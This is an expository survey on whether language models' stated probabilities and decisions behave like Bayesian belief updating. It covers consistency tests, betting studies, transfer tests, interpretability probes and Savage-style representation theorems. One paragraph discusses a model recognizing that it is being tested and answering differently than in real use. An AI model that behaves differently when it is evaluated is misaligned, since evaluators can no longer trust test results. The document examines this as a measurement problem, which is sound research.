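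If a patient's notes affect an agent's decision only through her credence that the patient is ill, then her decision gives no evidence of illness beyond a sincere report of that credence. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of being ill and diagnoses 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60, the decisions must reflect something in the notes that the probability leaves out. The probability doesn't have to be accurate for the model to pass this test. The model could pass even if 60 of the 100 patients were ill, as long as illness was equally common among those it diagnosed and those it didn't.

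All 16 pairings of a model and a task failed. The researchers estimated the mutual information between decision and illness given the stated probability. This quantity is zero if the decision adds no information about illness beyond that probability. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.42, and every confidence interval was above zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't change the result. The researchers also predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error.

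| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 |

By this measure the failures are often mild. The confidence interval for the improvement lies above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings, including all four for heart disease. For DeepSeek R1 on crying, adding the decision made the predictions worse, even though the mutual information was clearly positive. Either the prediction method couldn't use a weak signal, or the mutual information estimate was too high.

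A sincere model could also fail. Suppose it reasons afresh in each conversation and reaches a slightly different credence each time. If it honestly reports its credence in one conversation and honestly acts on its credence in another, the decision reflects a second assessment of the same notes, and two assessments together usually contain more information than one. Models do vary in this way each time they reason, so some of the 16 failures may come from unstable beliefs rather than from reports that leave something out.

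The researchers also tested whether decisions move in the right direction. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards acts that are worth more when the patient is ill than when he is healthy. The tester doesn't know how much more each act is worth to the model when the patient is ill, so a computer searches for values that would fit the model's decisions. No values would fit if, for example, a model that can only diagnose the disease or rule it out diagnosed patients more often at a stated 40% than at either 10% or 70%. In 9 of the 16 pairings, the decisions shifted clearly in one direction. In 6 others, the results were compatible with decisions that sometimes failed to shift but never shifted the wrong way. The only definite violation was Llama on fever. No model showed a clear shift on diabetes.

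A rational agent's credence shouldn't depend on what the agent stands to gain from it, so the researchers asked for each probability again after telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed substantially more.

The fourth test uses only stated probabilities. A model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, first without knowing some further fact about the patient and then for each value that fact could take. If it gives 0.50 for smokers and 0.20 for non-smokers, and considers the two equally likely, its probability for a patient whose smoking status it doesn't know should be 0.35, the average of the two. This is the equation behind the martingale property. The models' errors were mostly much larger than those of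 a statistical method trained on the true rates, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the tests involving decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

This averaging test comes closest of the four to testing updating, because it compares probabilities with and without a piece of information, but it involves no decisions. The other three compare answers based on the same notes, so they test consistency at a single point in time.

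### What a pass leaves open

As Yamin and colleagues point out, an agent that picks both its reported probability and its decision at random passes the information test, because its decisions reveal nothing about who is ill. It could also pass the direction test, because its rate of diagnosis is the same at every stated probability and so never moves the wrong way. To rule out this agent, or a model that makes the same decision about every patient, the tester must also require that decisions vary with the stated probability.

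A system that always reports the square of its credence passes both tests. It reports 0.36 when its credence is 0.60, and 0.04 when its credence is 0.20. A tester who knew the rule could recover the credence from the report, so the report leaves nothing out, and it rises whenever the credence does. This seriously limits what the tests can show about updating, because they accept any distortion that keeps the credences in order, whereas Bayes' theorem governs their size. A system that reports 0.04 before an alarm and 0.18 after it might have correctly updated its credence from 0.20 to 3/7.

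The tester can't correct the distortion, because she doesn't know what the model values. Suppose the squaring system treats a missed disease as twice as bad as a false diagnosis. It will diagnose whenever its credence is above 1/3, so whenever its reported probability is above 1/9. A tester who believes the reports will conclude that it treats a missed disease as eight times as bad. For this reason, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which infers what models value from their diagnoses, has to take their stated probabilities as given. It does check that its results hold when those probabilities are noisy and when they are asked for in other ways.

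Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests can refute a reported belief but never confirm it. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, adds that one can explain any behaviour as rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether choices can ever single out one set of credences, but a tester can at least narrow the possibilities by setting the payoffs.

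### Bets and contracts

A bet with known payoffs can reveal a number. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs m dollars. A bettor with a higher credence, p, who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth should spend this share of her money on it:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

If the price is 0.40 and her credence is 0.60, she should spend a third of her money. A tester who sees her do so can calculate her credence without asking her.

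*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) used bets of this kind to test seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. It was instructed to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss. On the real questions, no model chose the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

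The side a model bet on under one goal was strongly correlated with the side it bet on under the other, at about 0.85 to 0.90, so the choices weren't random. The bets agreed with one another better than they agreed with the model's stated beliefs. This mismatch between bets and stated beliefs didn't depend in any simple way on how accurate or well calibrated a model was.

The design may exaggerate the mismatch. The models gave their probabilities before they saw the market price, which is itself evidence. If a model gives a probability of 0.60, then sees a market price of 0.40 and lowers its credence to 0.50, it should still bet on the same side, but bet less than its first answer implies. The prompt also described the market as fair. If a model took this to mean that the price was the correct probability, it would expect no gain from either side, so its choice of side would not be evidence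 of its beliefs.

Models seem more consistent when there is no market price to weigh against their own estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of succeeding at a task and decided whether to accept a contract to do it. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and refused them when it was below. Expected utility theory predicts such a threshold for anyone who prefers more money to less, and its position depends on their attitude to risk.

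Smolin and Wilder checked whether models' thresholds for acting are correct. They wrote sets of three prompts that imply the same threshold for anyone who maximizes expected payoff. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt tells the model to act if the probability is above 20%. Another says that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the third offers a bet that wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. They then compared the instructed thresholds with the degree of belief at which each model began to act. Of the three models they present as examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B.

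They also found that, for the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. Pal and colleagues tested older models, which may explain much of the difference. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the mismatch remains in newer models.

Other studies set probabilities aside and test whether models' preferences satisfy economists' axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six such properties and found that models satisfied transitivity and two others perfectly or nearly perfectly. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, and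 that the results depend on the prompt and the model version. Passing these tests is little evidence that a system updates its beliefs, since a person who never changed her credence in anything could have perfectly transitive preferences.

### Choices after new evidence

None of these tests with bets, contracts or economic axioms compares a model's choices before and after a controlled piece of evidence. A tester could make this comparison with the pump problem by changing the stated cost of a missed fault and asking for a decision before and after the alarm. The table shows what an engineer who minimizes her expected loss would do.

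| Cost of a missed fault | Before the alarm (credence 0.20) | After the alarm, if she conditionalizes (3/7) | After the alarm, if she moves to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times that of a needless stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Twice that of a needless stop | Run | Stop | Stop |
| The same as a needless stop | Run | Run | Stop |

The decisions after the alarm show that the conditionalizing engineer's credence is between 1/3 and 1/2, and that the other engineer's is above 1/2. More cost levels would narrow these ranges. The test still assumes that the system accepts the stated costs and likelihoods, and that its preferences stay the same when the prompt changes. The last assumption is doubtful for some models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles models said they followed with those their choices suggested, and found that even small changes of context could alter the preferences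 the models expressed. If adding an alarm to the prompt makes a model more cautious in general, the model may stop the pump without changing its credence.

Some experiments give models new information and observe a choice, but they test only the direction of the response. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. Suppose a model treats this message as four times as likely when its answer is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' theorem, the answer remains more likely right than wrong only if the model's credence in it was above 0.80. Models should therefore keep confident answers more often than doubtful ones. The scores, which use next-word probabilities to measure confidence, run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of keeping answers always rises with confidence. Average scores ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.88 for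 GPT-4o mini. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 because it was more likely to give up answers in which it had been more confident.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a similar but weak pattern when models read text that contradicted what they knew. In six of eight models, higher stated confidence went with less willingness to follow the text, with correlations of about 0.16 to 0.23 in size. The correlations were close to zero for the other two, which were versions of Claude with and without extended thinking. Claude's confidence ratings varied more than any other model's, so a lack of variation can't explain its near-zero correlations.

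Pal and colleagues also tested directly whether models' probabilities, rather than their choices, followed Bayes' theorem. They showed models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They took the prior, likelihoods and posterior from next-word probabilities, and compared that posterior with the one Bayes' theorem gives from the prior and likelihoods. The average squared difference was 0.06 for Llama (a typical gap of about 24 percentage points) and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements made the predictions worse. This tests updating, but not whether the models would have acted on the new probabilities.

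The best evidence that choices follow a changed belief comes from Smolin and Wilder. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason repeatedly about the same case, and asked for both probabilities and decisions after each stretch of reasoning. Probabilities and decisions given after the same stretch generally predicted each other better than those given after different stretches. So when the reasoning changed the stated probability, the decisions tended to change with it. But the evidence about the case stayed the same, so this isn't a test of conditionalization. The same sentences in the reasoning could also have influenced both answers, without the probability influencing the decision.

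*From Prompts to Posteriors* describes a test that combines new evidence with choices. In an artificial world, a model has to classify a fictional protein. It chooses an experiment, sees the result, revises its probabilities and chooses again, while a Bayesian program does the same task independently. If the program finishes with a higher average probability on the correct class than the model does, the model may have updated badly or chosen uninformative experiments. To separate these faults, the researchers also calculate the probabilities a Bayesian would reach from the results of the model's own experiments. Any gap between those probabilities and the model's is a fault in updating, however well the model chose its experiments.

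## Can behaviour distinguish working out an answer from having stored it?

A system's reports and choices might agree with Bayes' theorem only because somebody stored the right answers in it. Changing the numbers in a textbook problem exposes a model that has memorized only the original version, but a larger store would include the answers to the new version too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block asked what would follow if a system had every answer stored.

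### A machine that looks up every reply

Block was responding to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 treating a machine as thinking if its typed conversation can't be distinguished from a person's. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Their machine takes whatever the questioner has typed so far, finds a stored conversation that begins the same way, and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long test just by searching a list, and any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

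Stored answers could also imitate belief updating. An engineer could calculate the posterior for every pump problem a tester might set and put the answers in a table. A machine that read from this table would give answers consistent with Bayes' theorem on every problem without weighing a prior against evidence.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, uses Block's argument to criticize how researchers evaluate AI. He compares the field to psychology before the late 1950s, in which behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. In his view, a claim that a system reasons is about how it produces its output, which tests of that output don't show. Turing defended behavioural tests by saying that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. Konigsberg replies that we know much more than that about other people, including that they have nervous systems and childhoods like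 ours, so the same answers should convince us less when they come from a machine.

Behavioural evidence can still help in studying processes, and Konigsberg himself calls it indispensable. After cognitive psychologists gave up behaviourism, they still relied heavily on behavioural experiments, but they designed them so that different processes would produce different results.

### How big the table has to be

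The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine, because the table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Any real machine that passed the test would have to produce its answers some other way. Block accepted that the table was physically impossible, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which has to hold for every conceivable machine. The reply is more useful to a tester, who deals only with real machines.

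For many probability problems, though, the table is small. Forty coin flips have 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, but a Bayesian who starts out thinking all biases are equally likely needs only the numbers of heads and tails. Her probability of heads on the next flip is a/(a + b), where a is the number of heads plus one and b is the number of tails plus one. After 25 heads and 15 tails, that is 26/42, or about 0.62. There is one possible pair of counts before any flips, two after one flip, and so on up to 41 after forty flips, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 41 = 861. A machine that counts heads and tails and looks up the answer in a table of 861 entries will therefore match the Bayesian on every sequence of up to 40 flips.

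The pump problem is hardly more demanding. If the prior and the two likelihoods are all whole percentages from 1% to 99%, there are 99³ = 970,299 possible problems, and a phone could store the answers to all of them.

So we can't conclude that a system calculates just because it is small enough to exist. Its size doesn't show that it relies on stored answers either, since a language model with billions of parameters has room for both the formula and the table.

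The line between storing and calculating isn't sharp. The coin machine looks up its answers, but it has to count first. A machine with the pump table could handle several alarms in a row by looking up the posterior after the first alarm and using it as the prior for the second. Apart from rounding errors, it would be right however many alarms went off. People do something similar when they multiply long numbers using memorised times tables.

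A tester can still detect a table by asking about cases it doesn't cover. The coin machine has no entry for 26 heads and 15 tails, whereas the formula gives 27/43. But if she doesn't know where the table ends, she can conclude from a pass only that any table covers the cases she tried. It is more useful to test whether a system has stored whole answers or parts it can use to make new ones.

### The transfer test

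Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed such a test for people. People perform almost as well as possible in many visual and movement tasks, and some researchers had concluded that the brain performs Bayesian calculations. Maloney and Mamassian considered this weak evidence, because a process very unlike Bayesian calculation can do nearly as well. For example, a learner could discover the best response to each combination of prior and evidence by trial and error.

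They solved this by changing the combinations. Suppose 20% of a factory's new pumps and 50% of its old pumps have worn bearings. The new pumps have heat alarms, which go off with probability 0.90 if the bearing is worn and 0.10 if it is good, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The old pumps have the usual vibration alarms, with a ratio of 3. A trainee inspects many pumps of both kinds. For each pump, she gives the probability that the bearing is worn and then finds out whether it was. Once she has learned to give the right answers, the tester swaps the alarms between the new and old pumps and stops telling her the results.

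| Pump and alarm | Stage | Correct probability after an alarm | Stored answer for the same pump | Stored answer for the same alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, heat | Training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Old, vibration | Training | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| New, vibration | Test | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Old, heat | Test | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

If the trainee has learned a prior for each kind of pump and a likelihood ratio for each kind of alarm, she can multiply the new pairs straight away. If she has stored only the two answers, she has none for the new pairs, and any answer she borrows from training will be about 0.7. The tester must withhold the results during the test because a trainee who only stores answers could learn the new ones from them. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, describe the aim as finding out whether a person can store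 and recall priors, likelihoods and payoffs independently.

The swap also reduces the joint-test problem, in which a tester can't tell a faulty update from an unexpected prior or likelihood. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the odds for the two trained pairs must have the same product as the odds for the two swapped pairs:

9/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 9 = 27/4

This equality holds whatever priors and likelihood ratios the trainee has, provided she thinks each alarm works equally well on both kinds of pump. The tester doesn't need to know those values, but does need to check that the trainee's answers vary, because someone who always said 0.72 would also satisfy the equation.

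### What people do

*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 experiment by Sato and Kording that came close to a swap. People guessed the position of a hidden target from a cue that was either precise or vague. They first practised with both cues while the target's positions were spread either narrowly or widely. The spread then changed, and they practised with only one cue. When the other cue returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight than before. They had combined the new prior with a familiar kind of evidence, although they had never seen the two together.

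Kiryakova and her colleagues tried a harder version, in which people searched for a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots scattered around the octopus gave a clue to its position. There was a black octopus and a white one, each with its own usual place, and one strayed further than the other. The best guess is a weighted average of the usual place and the centre of the dots, where the weight on the dots is:

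(spread of the octopus)² / [(spread of the octopus)² + (spread of the dots)² / 8]

The octopus that strayed further had a spread of 2.5% of the screen's width. The correct weight for this octopus is 0.85 when the dots are spread by 3% and 0.58 when they are spread by 6%. Participants practised for 900 trials with dots spread by 0.6% or 3%, then began to see dots spread by 6%.

The 26 people in the first experiment relied slightly less on the widely spread dots than on the 3% dots, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 other people that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved about, and the difference was significant. In both experiments, people relied on the more scattered dots far more than they should have. Their weight on the new dots also didn't fall with practice, as it would have if they had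 been building up a table.

Maloney and Zhang report clearer successes when the payoffs changed rather than the evidence. In one experiment, people learned to time a reaching movement and then faced new rewards and penalties for arriving early or late. They chose nearly the best timing, with no sign of gradual learning. In another, mice had to decide when to leave one feeding place for another, given how uncertain they were about the time. They also came close to the best timing and showed no clear improvement with practice. If these count as passes, an animal can pass a transfer test without anything like explicit reasoning about probabilities.

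When someone passes a test, several rival explanations remain possible. In the octopus experiment, someone following the rule "trust the dots less when they are more scattered" could pass without knowing the priors. Kiryakova and colleagues compared three models, and the best fit was one in which people consider their own error in finding the centre of the dots but ignore how far the dots are scattered. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) caution that the success of Bayesian models of perception doesn't show that people perform full probabilistic calculations. Wei and Hahn write in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* that it is unclear how far a person's prior, likelihood and payoffs can be recovered from behaviour.

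The swap rules out more rival explanations than the octopus task does, because a trainee can't pass it by following the alarms alone. She could still pass by learning a score for each kind of pump and each kind of alarm and adding the two scores. But if the pump's score is the logarithm of the prior odds and the alarm's is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, adding them applies Bayes' theorem. Whether such scores would be degrees of belief depends on what counts as having a belief.

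### Language models trained to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that has learned to imitate Bayesian updating in one task can do it in others. In the main task, a model spends five rounds with the same simulated user. In each round it recommends one of three flights, then finds out which one the user preferred. Each user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which the model has to infer from the choices. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to calculate the exact posterior over them after each choice. The program picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

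Three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, barely did better than guessing, and four more rounds of information hardly helped. The researchers then trained one copy of each model on the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and another copy on the flights the users preferred. The table shows how often each model was right after the final round, in percent. A random guess is right about 33% of the time on flights and hotels.

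| Model | Further training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian program | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian program | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian program | 68 | 59 | 69 |

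All the further training was on flights, so the models can't have stored the answers about hotels or shopping during it. They must have learned something more general. Part of what they learned was probably just to pay attention to the user's choices, since the models trained on correct answers improved too. The extra benefit of imitating the Bayesian program was 9 to 13 percentage points on hotels, but only 3 to 12 on shopping.

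Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models learned probabilistic reasoning skills that transfer to new tasks. One result counts against the simpler explanation that the models learned to recommend whatever most resembles the user's earlier choices. A user's choice between two flights that differ only in price is better evidence of how much price matters to them than a choice between flights that differ in every way. The Gemma model trained on the program's recommendations was considerably more sensitive to how informative the choices were than the one trained on correct answers, and the original model wasn't sensitive to this at all.

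Still, moving from flights to hotels is a weaker test than the swap. The hotel task has new features, but there are still four of them, and the user's choices still faithfully follow fixed preferences. A closer equivalent of the swap would be to tell the model that most users care only about price, or that this user often chooses carelessly. An agent who conditionalizes would immediately change her prior in the first case and give each choice less weight in the second.

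The researchers also tested the models on choices made by 500 real people, who didn't always follow their stated preferences. The models trained on the program's recommendations improved from round to round and did better than the program. This shows that they can handle unreliable evidence, but it doesn't show that they estimated how unreliable it was, because the program they outperformed treated every choice as a reliable sign of the person's preferences.

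Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested the same models further in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, reporting mainly on Gemma. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program's best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the user's choices made no significant difference to either copy, as Bayes' theorem requires. Replacing one choice with a random one also made no significant difference, but replacing three reduced both copies' agreement with the program.

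The mistakes also followed a pattern that a noisy calculation would produce but a table of stored answers with random gaps would not. When the Bayesian-trained model picked the wrong flight, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 26%. Both models made more mistakes when the program itself had no clear favourite.

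### Familiar questions and recognizable tests

A tester can be sure that a problem is new to a model only if she knows what the model was trained on. Test questions and their solutions often end up in training text, and the companies that build the strongest models mostly don't publish that text. She can instead generate new problems for each test and compare the model's results on them with its results on published problems of equal difficulty. If the model does much better on the published problems, it has probably stored some of the answers.

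Changing the numbers in a problem rules out a stored answer, but the model may still have stored the method. A model that has read thousands of solved problems about medical tests may recognize the pattern, insert the numbers and calculate the posterior correctly. A person who has learned Bayes' theorem does the same, so this is not a defect. To find out whether the model uses the method when nothing in the problem suggests it, a tester can describe the evidence without percentages, or spread it across a long report about something else. Qiu and colleagues' flight task is a test of this type, because it never mentions probability.

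A model may also recognize that it is being tested. If it answers differently on tests than in ordinary use, even a perfect score is weak evidence of how it will update when someone relies on it. This difference can arise without any intent to deceive. Problems with neat percentages and a single correct answer resemble exam questions, and the model may have learned in training to calculate carefully on those and answer more casually elsewhere.

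This matters for the as-if claim, which covers cases nobody has tried, including real use. A tester can make her questions look like ordinary requests, or compare the model's test answers with a sample of its answers to real users. But she can't be certain the disguise worked. If she asks the model whether it recognized the test, its reply may also depend on whether it did.

Konigsberg agrees that many current tests contain material from training, but he thinks better tests of the same kind would not answer his objection, because they would still measure only outputs. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can study more directly how it produces those outputs.

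### What opening the system adds

In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with a memory on simple prediction and gambling tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. The networks came to behave almost exactly like Bayesian programs for the same tasks. To test whether the two also worked alike internally, the researchers learned a translation from the internal state of one system to that of the other. They then transferred a state partway through a task and checked whether the second system carried on as the first would have. It mostly did, so each could approximately simulate the other.

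For a coin, the Bayesian program's state is just the two counts. A successful translation shows that the network has kept the information in those counts and uses it in a similar way. The translation doesn't distinguish a network that applies the formula from one that looks answers up in something like the 861-entry table, because both need to track the same counts.

Modern language models are transformers, networks that can refer back to all the earlier text at each step. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Akyürek and colleagues found that as transformers get larger, they learn from examples in a prompt more like a Bayesian estimator. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. After each symbol, an observer who knows the process can calculate the probability of each hidden state.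 The researchers could read these probabilities from the networks' activity with a linear formula. In some cases, the activity also distinguished between sets of probabilities that gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. A test of next-symbol predictions alone would miss this difference.

These networks were far smaller than commercial models, and each learned from an artificial process with a known solution. Finding the probabilities in a network's activity also doesn't show that the network uses them. Tsvilodub and her colleagues looked for the beliefs in the models trained on flights, and also examined whether the models used them.

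The researchers could read approximate priors and posteriors about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations. They then altered the activity in those layers to resemble the typical pattern for, say, a user who strongly prefers cheap flights. If the model acts on its belief about the user, its recommendation should change exactly when the program's would under the altered belief. On a measure of this agreement, where 0.5 is roughly chance, the Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other 0.52. Adding random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

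The model trained on correct answers therefore seems to contain information that it doesn't fully use. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used the beliefs they had read from it to calculate the best flight themselves, agreement with the program rose from 69% to 78%. For the Bayesian-trained model, it rose only from 84% to 86%. Both models had passed the checks on order and random choices, so those checks couldn't have revealed this difference. Block's machine and a thinking person would behave identically, but these two models didn't, because the Bayesian-trained one agreed with the program more often.

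The intervention also has limits. An activity pattern that represents "this user wants cheap flights" is hard to tell apart from one that represents "recommend cheap flights", because both lead to similar choices. The researchers also had to alter eight layers and more than thirty positions in the text to get an effect, so the change may have included more than a belief. They conclude that the Bayesian-trained model only partly acts on its beliefs and isn't a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

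A mechanism found inside a network may also be hard to classify as either calculation or storage. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) describes circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier passage in the prompt that matches the current one and copy what came next. These circuits account for part of a transformer's ability to learn from examples. The review treats this copying as one way a network approximates a Bayesian prediction, although it also resembles lookup.

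Tsvilodub and her colleagues also explored whether the Bayesian-trained model revises a belief at all. It might carry a running posterior from one round to the next, or it might reread all the user's earlier choices each time it makes a recommendation. Both methods give the same answers if carried out perfectly. When the researchers blocked connections in the network so that only the running posterior was possible, agreement with the program fell from 84% to 56%. When they allowed only rereading, agreement fell to 68%. The model may therefore rely more on rereading the evidence than on updating an earlier conclusion, although neither method alone accounts for its performance.

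## Does behaving like a Bayesian amount to having degrees of belief?

Suppose a tester could watch a system make every choice it might ever face, and all of them matched the choices of an agent who conditionalizes. The as-if claim would then be true. Many economists and some philosophers would add that the system has credences, because they think having credences is just choosing in the right pattern. Their best support is the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives an agent's credences from her preferences.

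### What Savage proved

Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, a consequence is something that might happen to the agent, and an act gives her a consequence in each state. Running the pump, for instance, leads to a breakdown if the bearing is worn and to normal production if it isn't.

He then listed conditions for her preferences between acts. They have to be transitive, for example, and replacing a worse consequence with a better one mustn't make an act worse. Savage proved that if her preferences meet all the conditions, there is exactly one probability function p that, together with some utility function u, makes her preferences agree with this formula:

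expected utility of an act = sum over states of p(state) × u(consequence in that state)

The agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

A lottery shows roughly how preferences can determine a numerical credence. Suppose the engineer can choose between a bet that pays $100 if the bearing is worn and a set of tickets that pays $100 if one of them wins a 100-ticket draw. If she doesn't care which tickets she holds, and she prefers the bet to 19 tickets but prefers 21 tickets to the bet, her credence that the bearing is worn is about 0.20. Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states because he needed events that he could divide as finely as he liked. Others have since proved similar results for finitely many states.

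The uniqueness of p depends on two assumptions that preferences can't confirm. One is that the agent values acts by multiplying credences by utilities and adding up the results. The other is that a consequence is worth the same to her whatever the state. If we drop either assumption, different credences can produce the same preferences.

### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, dropped the assumption about how the agent values acts. Replace each credence p with b = 9p + 1, so that an impossible claim gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. Then replace expected utility with this rule:

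value of an act = sum over states of [b(state) × u(consequence) − u(consequence)]

Since b − 1 = 9p, the value of every act is nine times its expected utility, so preferences stay the same. The table shows the engineer's decision before the alarm, assuming a missed fault loses 2 units of utility and a needless stop loses 1.

| Act | Expected utility | Value by Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 0.20 × −2 = −0.4 | (2.8 × −2) + 2 = −3.6 |
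| Stop the pump | 0.80 × −1 = −0.8 | (8.2 × −1) + 1 = −7.2 |

She runs the pump either way. But 2.8 and 8.2 aren't probabilities, since they add up to 11 on a scale where certainty is 10. Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilistic credences isn't the same as having them.

The update rule also takes another form. An agent with these numbers makes the same choices as a conditionalizer only if she revises them as follows:

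b_new(H) = 9 × [b(H and E) − 1] / [b(E) − 1] + 1

Before the alarm, the engineer assigns 2.62 to a worn bearing together with an alarm, and 4.78 to an alarm. If she hears the alarm, the rule gives 9 × 1.62/3.78 + 1, or about 4.86, which corresponds to a credence of 3/7. If she instead used the ordinary ratio, 2.62/4.78, and multiplied it by 10, she would get about 5.48. This corresponds to a credence of about 0.50, so some of her choices would change.

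One response is to treat as real only what all such representations share. Zynda thought this might leave only the ranking of an agent's beliefs from weakest to strongest. Conditionalization would then lose most of its content, because credences of 0.35 and 0.43 can have the same place in that ranking.

Edward Elliott argues in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that we don't have to give up so much, because Zynda has only changed the notation. He compares credences to lengths. We could replace a length of L metres with the number 10 to the power L. We would then multiply the numbers for two rods laid end to end instead of adding them, and physicists would have to rewrite the law that relates a spring's stretch to the force on it, but the springs would behave as before. Adding lengths in metres would still be meaningful, even though addition has no use on the other scale.

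Alan Hájek objects that Zynda's numbers are real rivals to probabilities, since they include values like 2.8, which by definition can't be a probability. Elliott replies that an agent's credences aren't numbers. They are probably patterns of connections in her brain, and more than one set of numbers can represent them. Coherence requires that some probability function represent them correctly.

### Same choices, different beliefs

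For Elliott, a redescription that preserves preferences is just a change of notation only if each new credence depends only on the old credence, each new utility depends only on the old utility, and any set of credences can still be combined with any set of utilities. Zynda's scale meets this standard. A credence of 0.20 always becomes 2.8, whatever the agent wants.

Suppose instead that an engineer's credences are the squares of the usual ones, but she takes their square roots before weighing up her options. She makes the same choices as her colleagues. Her credences are incoherent, because she gives 0.04 to the bearing being worn and 0.64 to its being good, and these don't add up to 1. They still obey the ratio formula for conditionalization, because 0.18²/0.42² is the square of 3/7. On the usual reading of theories that transform credences before weighing options, she differs from her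 colleagues in both her beliefs and her attitude to risk, and the two differences cancel out in her choices.

Utilities that vary with the state are a bigger obstacle to inferring credences from choices. Suppose Carla gives a wet summer and a dry summer a credence of 0.5 each. An investment would be worth 10 to her if the summer is wet and 6 if it is dry, so the two states contribute 5 and 3 to its expected utility. Dan's credences are 0.25 for wet and 0.75 for dry, but everything is worth twice as much to him as to Carla in a wet summer and two-thirds as much in a dry one. The investment is therefore worth 20 to him if the summer is wet and 4 if it is dry, and the contributions are again 5 and 3. Carla's and Dan's contributions match in this way for every other act too, so they always choose alike despite their different credences.

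Savage's conditions don't exclude Dan. He ranks consequences in the same order in both kinds of summer, as the conditions require. They can't also require the difference between two consequences to matter equally to him in both, because his preferences would be the same whether or not it did.

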